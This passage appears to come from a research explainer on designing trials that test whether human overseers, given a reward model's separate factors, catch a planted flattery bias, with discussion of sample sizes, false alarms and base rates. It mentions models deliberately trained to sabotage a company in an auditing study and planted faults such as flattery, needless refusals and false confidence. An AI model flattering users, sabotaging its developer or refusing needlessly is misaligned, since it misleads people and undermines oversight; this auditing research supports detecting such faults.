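so the true improvement could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 points. The factors probably helped, but the benefit could be small or very large. Sixty people per group give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The comparison with shuffled descriptions is less conclusive. The difference of 15 points has an interval from about −2 to 32, so the correct descriptions may have made no difference to detection. The trial would need about 163 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 15 points. Testers who mainly want to know whether the descriptions are useful should plan for this larger number.

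False alarms also weaken the result. People given factors wrongly reported flattery in the clean model slightly more often than people given total scores. Subtracting false alarms from detections reduces the advantage of factors from 25 points to 20, with an interval from about −1 to 41 if we treat all the reports as independent. If 18 people given factors had raised a false alarm instead of 9, the advantage would have been only 5 points, and the factors would mainly have made people more likely to report flattery, whether or not it was there.

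How much false alarms matter depends on how common the fault is. Suppose that 10 of every 100 reward models favour flattery. Overseers with factors would correctly flag 7 of them and wrongly flag 13 or 14 of the other 90. Overseers with total scores would correctly flag 4 or 5 and wrongly flag 9. In both cases, only about a third of the flagged models would have the fault. Factors would still be worthwhile if a second check is easy, since overseers would catch more of the faulty models.

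Clean models are therefore as important as faulty ones, and a trial needs enough reviews of them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included both in a test of Anthropic's auditing methods. A person working with an AI agent flagged all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still leave both unflagged a quarter of the time.

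In the flattery trial, someone who finds the fault in one model may then look for it in the next. Testers should therefore also compare the groups using only each person's first review, even though this halves the number of reviews.

A trial with one faulty model provides evidence about only one fault, however many people take part. Testers could plant other faults in separate models, such as a preference for long answers, needless refusals or false confidence. They could also vary how they plant them. In AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models. At least one planted fault, such as a failure to penalise invented sources, should have no matching factor. If overseers with factors miss this fault more often than overseers with total scores, the factors are drawing attention away from the answers, as the coefficients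 did with the apartments.
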